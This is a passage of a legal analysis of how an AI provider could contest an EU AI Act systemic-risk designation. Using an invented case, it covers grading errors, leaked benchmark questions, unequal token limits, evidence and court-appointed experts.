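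Judges will almost certainly interpret "match" for themselves and check the compute figures, since none of the cases supports the opposite view. They would also very likely annul a designation if the Commission had ignored a factor that could have changed the result. The duty to examine everything relevant was central to the Munich microscope case in 1991, and the Court of Justice enforced it again in 2025.

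It is less certain that courts would defer to the Commission's weighing of results, because *Crédit lyonnais* concerned a possible future crisis and judges may demand more of a comparison between finished models. Their approach to the size of the permitted gap is the hardest to predict, since they could treat it as part of the meaning of "match" or as a calibration like the ten tractors.

If the Court of Justice, ruling on ByteDance's appeal, adopts the limited-review formula that the General Court left out, the Commission can expect more deference when it rejects a provider's attempt to rebut the compute presumption. The order of cases will also matter. The Commission will probably designate a model that obviously belongs in the class before a doubtful one. A court that upholds the easy designation may describe the Commission's discretion in broad terms, which the Commission could then quote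 in harder cases.

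## Evidence a provider could use against the finding

Judges focus most on the facts and on what the Commission considered, so a provider's best evidence will usually concern how the Commission ran and graded its tests.

### An invented designation

A provider has trained a model with 6 × 10^24 operations. That is below the compute threshold, so no presumption applies and the Commission has to prove its case. The AI Office runs five tests of 400 questions each and uses the percentage of correct answers across all 2,000 as a composite score. The best model gets 74 and the provider's model gets 71. The Commission treats any model within five points of the best as a match. The provider can comment until 23 April, and the Commission designates the model on 21 May.

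The provider has four answers. The review column is an inference from the earlier cases.

| The provider's answer | Gap if it is right | Best proof | Legal ground | Likely review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model scoring 83 came out on 30 April | 12 points | Dated release records and a score on the same tests | Failure to examine a relevant fact | Close |
| A grading error added 5 points to its own score | 8 points | The raw answers, regraded by people | Factual error | Close |
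| One test's questions had leaked into its training data | 5.75 points without that test | Training data records and a rerun on new questions | Relevant factor overlooked, or an implausible result | Close if the decision ignores the leak, otherwise light |
| Its model had more computing time per question | Unknown without a rerun | Test settings and an independent rerun at equal limits | Comparison on unequal terms | Close on the settings, light on the choice of limit |

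### The model that scored 83

The Commission had to decide on the facts as they stood on 21 May, as the Marketplace case showed. The release date is easy to prove with the developer's announcement and change log, and with evidence of when EU customers could first use the model.

The score is harder to prove. The AI Act refers to capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced models. If the new model's score of 83 comes from its developer's own publicity and from different tests, it is not comparable with the provider's 71. If somebody first measured it in June, the Commission could reply that nobody had recorded it by 21 May. The provider should therefore have an independent evaluator test the new model as soon as it is on sale, and send the result to the Commission at once.

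An announcement without a release would be much weaker evidence. In *Fincantieri*, the General Court noted that even an invitation to prepare a grant is not yet a commitment to pay (paragraph 53).

The Commission's best reply is that the Act refers to the most advanced "models", in the plural. The model at 74 was the best in the world until 30 April and could still be one of the most advanced. If the leading three now score 83, 74 and 73, the provider's model is within five points of two of them. Judges would decide for themselves what "most advanced" means, and they might accept this argument, but the Commission must have made it in its decision. If the decision does not mention the new model, the provider has a good chance of annulment, though the Commission could correct the omission later.

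### A hundred wrong marks

A score five points too high on 2,000 questions means the grader wrongly marked 100 answers as correct. Errors of that size happen. Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, examined the code that grades multiple-choice tests for models that read images. They regraded stored answers from five small open models, changing only the rule for answers that did not clearly choose an option.

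A test of 1,670 questions about industrial products was officially scored by matching each model's reply to the answer option it most resembled. One model was asked whether a part was defective and replied, "The object is a nail", which the grader counted as a correct "Yes". Pixtral-12B scored 65.6 percent under this rule, but 44.4 percent when the grader counted unclear answers as wrong. Another model fell from 74.1 to 52.2 percent. The other three models' scores did not change because they answered in the required format.

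Leading models usually follow the format, so the Commission could argue that this problem seldom affects them. But Hasan and Lwowski also found that one reasoning model's score changed by 9.5 points depending on whether the grader kept the first or the last option letter in the model's text, even though the model always gave a readable answer.

To prove the error, the provider needs the raw answers and a new grading by a different grader, because the same one would probably repeat its mistakes. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) warns that a grader can be "byte-identical on re-run, and still be wrong". Its human reviewers looked at 34 answers that the original grader had failed and a second automated check had passed, and they agreed with the second check on 30.

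An expert report could copy the method of Hasan and Lwowski, whose human graders saw the question, the options and the model's response, but not the correct answer or any grader's verdict. Two people independently graded 40 answers and agreed on 38. The report should also separate causes of error, as *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) does by sorting apparent failures into mistakes by the model, mistakes by the grader and defects in the question or its reference answer.

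The grading errors the paper describes mostly lowered the model's score, because graders failed to recognise correct answers in an unusual form. If a provider regrades only the answers it wants to lose, the Commission can therefore look for correct answers that the grader wrongly failed. If it finds 60, the provider's score becomes 71 − 5 + 3 = 69, and the five-point gap still counts as a match.

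The provider also has to regrade the best model's answers. If the grader inflated both models' scores equally, the corrected scores are 66 and 69, and the gap between them is unchanged. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) reports a similar case, where a grader from a different model family gave scores about 11.5 points higher but ranked the systems in the same order.

The grading error is the provider's strongest argument if it affected only the provider's model. Whether the grader followed its own rule is a question of fact, and the corrected gap of eight points fails the Commission's own test. The argument is weaker if the grader worked as intended and the provider just prefers another rule, because judges would probably treat the choice of a defensible rule as part of the Commission's method.

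### Questions in the training data

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documents a severe leak of test questions. The researchers gave four publicly available base models (models before their final training) a few solved examples and a question, and let them keep writing after the answer. They counted another test question as leaked only if a model reproduced it in full with its reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 percent of HumanEval, a programming test, and 80 percent of GSM8K, a school mathematics test. When the researchers counted every leaked question as wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first to last of the four.

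Counting leaked questions as wrong probably overcorrects, because a model could have solved some of them anyway. On HumanEval, this rule reduced ERNIE's score from 100 to under 4, surely far less than it could manage without the leak. The same model reproduced nothing from MATH-500, a mathematics test, so a leak in one test does not prove a leak in another.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the benefit of leaked questions more directly, by training one small model with and without the questions from six benchmarks. Training on the questions raised the model's average score by 10.8 points, but the gain was 18 points on one mathematics competition and zero on another. The provider therefore has to show how much the leak affected the score on the particular test at issue.

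In the example, the provider's model scored 90 on the leaked test and averaged 66.25 on the other four. The best model scored 82 on the leaked test and averaged 72 on the others. Without the leaked test, the gap is 72 − 66.25 = 5.75 points, which is just outside the Commission's limit. With 1,600 questions left, the margin of error is about three points either way, so the Commission could reasonably call this result inconclusive. A rerun on newly written questions would be better evidence than removing the test.

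The Commission would also reply that the best model may have seen the same questions. This is a serious point, because the provider cannot inspect a rival's training data. The Commission would add that the provider let the leak happen, which should not matter much, since the provider's carelessness does not make the score more accurate. But the provider knew its own data best, and it will have trouble blaming the Commission for overlooking a leak that the provider never reported.

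If the decision ignores a leak that the provider had reported, the relevant-factors test from the titanium dioxide case applies.

### More computing time per question

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four models at seven limits on answer length, measured in tokens, the pieces of words that a model writes one at a time. On the GSM8K benchmark, LLaMA-3.3 70B scored 62.4 percent and GPT-OSS 20B scored 48.6 percent at a limit of 256 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS scored 94.9 percent, the highest score of the four. The leading model changed with the limit on all three benchmarks, though some leads were too small to be statistically significant.

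The study supports the provider's objection in principle, but it cannot show the size of the effect in this case. Its models are small and its limits short by the standards of late 2026. It also found that raising the limit sometimes made answers worse. On 19 percent of a set of graduate-level science questions, LLaMA-3 8B answered correctly at a lower limit but incorrectly at a higher one, even after the researchers excluded runs that the limit had cut off.

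The provider therefore has to rerun both models at the same limits, preferably several. Suppose that when both models have the longer limit, the provider's model still scores 71 and the best model's score rises to 77. The gap is then six points, and the two models no longer match under the Commission's rule.

The Commission could reply that equal limits are not always fair. Generating the same number of tokens can take one model far longer than another, and the Act is concerned with what a model can do, so the Commission might reasonably give each model the settings its developer recommends. Guedes de Souza and Panisson themselves consider it legitimate to measure either what a model can answer within a limit or what it can answer given enough room. Judges would probably accept a reasoned choice between the two, but they would be less forgiving if the AI Office had not noticed that the limits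 differed.

The provider cannot simply add its corrections together, because the errors may overlap. If all 100 wrong marks were in the leaked test, removing that test also removes them, and the gap is still 5.75 points. If the wrong marks were spread evenly over the five tests, the gap without the leaked test is 10.75 points. An expert report should give one combined figure and explain the overlap.

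### The other Annex XIII criteria

The Commission's best reply to all four answers may be that it relied on more than the tests. For example, its decision might also record that the model has 40,000 registered business users in the EU and can use software tools for hours without supervision.

If the court rejects the test results, whether the user numbers can save the designation depends on how the Commission wrote its decision. If it found that the model's reach gives it an impact equivalent to that of the most advanced models even if its capabilities fall short, the provider must also rebut that finding. If it wrote only that the user numbers "confirm" the test results, they probably cannot support the designation on their own. The Commission could not start treating them as an independent reason in court, as the Intel recalculation shows.

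The provider could also argue that reach alone is never enough, because the Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. The words "or an impact" in Article 51(1)(b) favour the Commission on this point. However, having 40,000 business users only triggers the presumption that the model has a high impact on the internal market, which is one criterion among several. The Commission would still have to explain why that impact is equivalent to a frontier model's. Training compute is also an Annex XIII criterion, and the figure of 6 × 10^24 operations favours the provider.

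### What to file before the decision

The provider should submit all four answers to the Commission before 21 May, because the General Court refused to consider ByteDance's late evidence. A provider below the compute threshold has no presumption to rebut, so it could argue that the more generous practice from competition cases should apply to it, but it would be unwise to rely on this.

The new model came out a week after the time for comments ended, so the provider has to write to the Commission again. Under the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, a digital document counts as received on the day the Commission acknowledges it, but it doesn't count as received if part of it is unusable. These rules concern evaluations and fines, but a provider facing designation would do well to follow them and insist on an acknowledgement. Article 13 also lets a provider ask for more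 time, with reasons, before a deadline expires. It refers to time limits under the AI Act generally, so the provider could try to rely on it for a designation, although Article 1 gives the regulation a narrower scope.

The provider's objections should be specific enough for an official to check. If it objects that the grader accepted answer 212 in test 3 although the model chose no option, the Commission must look at that answer, which it need not do for a general complaint about unreliable grading. The provider should also ask for the test settings and both models' raw answers, and offer to pay for an independent rerun.

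Relying on evidence that the provider creates after the decision is risky. In *Case T-1078/23* (2026), the Meta judgment, the General Court held that the Commission could not have ignored Meta's survey, because Meta carried it out only after the designation (paragraph 55). A new test of the model in June would be open to the same objection. A June report on how the AI Office graded the original answers is safer, because the grading mistake already existed on 21 May.

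### Keeping a record when logging is off

If the Commission has logging disabled during an evaluation, the provider should ask in writing which records it may keep. The model version, settings, start and end times and token count per request do not reveal the test questions. The token counts could settle much of the dispute about computing time, at least for the provider's own model.

The provider can then ask the Commission to keep everything else. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, describe a record from which another person can check a test. It includes:

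- every command or request the model sent to a tool, with the time where available and a pointer to the raw log
- the files or answers the model submitted, with their hashes (digital fingerprints that change if anyone alters a file)
- the score, the grader's message and the number of the question

If the Commission gives the provider hashes of the test files on the day of the test, the provider can later check that nobody has changed the files, without seeing the questions in the meantime. If the Commission refuses, the provider has the refusal in writing and can ask a court to draw conclusions from it.

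The provider may have to argue separately for access to the record. Even in proceedings for a fine, the European Commission's regulation excludes the Commission's internal documents from the file. The Commission might describe the model's raw answers as internal working material, and the provider should reply that they are the evidence for the finding.

In court, a provider can ask the judges to order the Commission to produce documents, but Lenovo's experience suggests that suspicion alone will not persuade them. The EU Court of Justice's *Case C‑136/24 P* may help. It was a damages case against the EU border agency Frontex over pushbacks in the Aegean Sea, and its headnote refers to "prima facie evidence" (evidence convincing at first sight) and to the General Court's duty to investigate. A provider could argue that it too should need only initial evidence when the authority holds the rest.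 The comparison is imperfect, because an AI company has far more means to gather evidence than a person at sea.

### Asking the court to appoint an expert

Article 25 of the Court's Statute allows the EU courts to commission an expert's report, but they rarely do. Barbier de la Serre and Sibony, in *Expert Evidence Before the EC Courts*, knew of only 25 cases up to January 2008, many of them about medical questions or the amount of damages. In competition law they found only two groups of cases, about dyes and wood pulp, where the question was whether companies that behaved alike had colluded.

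An applicant that asks the court to appoint an expert has to explain which facts the expert should establish and why they matter, and it usually needs some initial evidence of its own. If the judges agree, they hear the parties and set the expert's questions and a deadline. The parties can object to the expert and may later be able to question him or her. The losing party normally pays the costs, and the process adds at least a few months to the case.

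Barbier de la Serre and Sibony think judges also fear an expert would lead them to replace the authority's assessment with their own. In the Munich microscope case, Advocate General Jacobs said the Court must be prepared to commission an expert report in an appropriate case, but the Court did not commission one.

The courts seem no more generous in more recent practice. Sobotta (2019), in *The role of science in environmental adjudication*, describes the power as "of extremely limited practical relevance". Sobotta, who worked for an Advocate General but was giving a personal view, also doubts that judges would regard an error as manifest if they needed special expertise to find it. A provider that argues that only an expert can see the mistake therefore makes it appear less manifest.

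The provider could avoid much of this problem by asking for an expert to settle a narrow question of fact: how many of the 2,000 answers the grader marked wrongly under the Commission's own rule. In a case about gas tariffs, the Court commissioned a report because the Commission and the applicants had given contradictory information, and two conflicting counts of the wrong marks would be similar. The Court would almost certainly refuse to have an expert decide whether the model matches the most advanced ones, because that assessment is the Commission's to make.

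The provider can submit its own expert's report, as parties often do. Article 85 of the General Court's rules of procedure (2015) covers the parties' evidence, which they should normally submit in the first exchange of written arguments. Article 96 covers reports that the court commissions.

### Evidence that will probably fail

A provider will not win the case with an expert who simply disagrees with the Commission. Sobotta writes that the authority's expert evidence normally carries more weight, and that opposing evidence has to be much more convincing. An argument that biology deserved twice the weight would be just another opinion, so the expert would need to show an error, such as a Commission spreadsheet that counted biology twice by mistake.

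Submitting a large volume of evidence does not help either if the provider does not explain what it proves. Fincantieri cited several pages of its proposal as proof that it had a concrete technical concept, but did not explain how they proved it. The General Court read the pages and found that they supported the evaluators (paragraphs 64 to 66). A provider that attaches 300 pages of test results without explaining what they show could harm its case in the same way.

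The provider's marketing may hurt its case more. Suppose its website says that the model "matches the best in the world" and displays the score of 90 from the leaked test. If the provider argues in court that the score is not real, the Commission could use the website against it, as the General Court allowed with Meta's investor documents. The provider could limit the damage if it had claimed parity only in programming, or had corrected the page when it discovered the leak.

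A provider is also unlikely to succeed with a rerun under conditions chosen to produce a low score. An error will not help the provider if correcting it would leave the finding unchanged. For example, if marking errors had added only one point to the model's score, the gap would be four points and the model would still match.

### What a win brings

If the provider wins, the General Court annuls the designation retroactively, so a fine for breaching duties that depended on it would lose its basis. The provider can normally recover its legal costs, but to recover the money it spent on evaluations and reports in the meantime, it would have to claim damages and show a sufficiently serious breach of the law, which an ordinary mistake in grading might not be.

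The Commission does not have to repeat the whole procedure, and can usually resume it at the point where it went wrong. What it can do next depends on why it lost:

- If it ignored the model that scored 83, it can explain which models count as the most advanced and compare the provider's model with them.
- If it graded the answers wrongly, it has to use the corrected 66. It could designate the model again only by justifying a wider limit than five points or by relying on other criteria.
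- If it overlooked the leak or the unequal computing time, it can run better tests and may well get the same result.
- If it only gave poor reasons, it can write better ones.

Annulment for the grading error therefore helps a provider more than annulment for inadequate reasons. A provider with several good arguments should ask the court to rule on the factual ones. The court may decline, because one valid ground is enough to annul the decision.

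Delay would help the provider more than it helped the universities in the Cyber case, where the Commission refused the exemption again within seven months. An Article 52(4) designation imposes duties from the day the provider learns of it, so the Commission would have to base a new decision on a current comparison. If the judgment took two years, a model that scored 71 at the start would probably be far behind the leading models by then.

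However, the provider may have improved the model in the meantime. Since the Commission treats later versions as the same model, it could designate the model again based on its current capabilities, and the provider's evidence about the old tests would be of little use.
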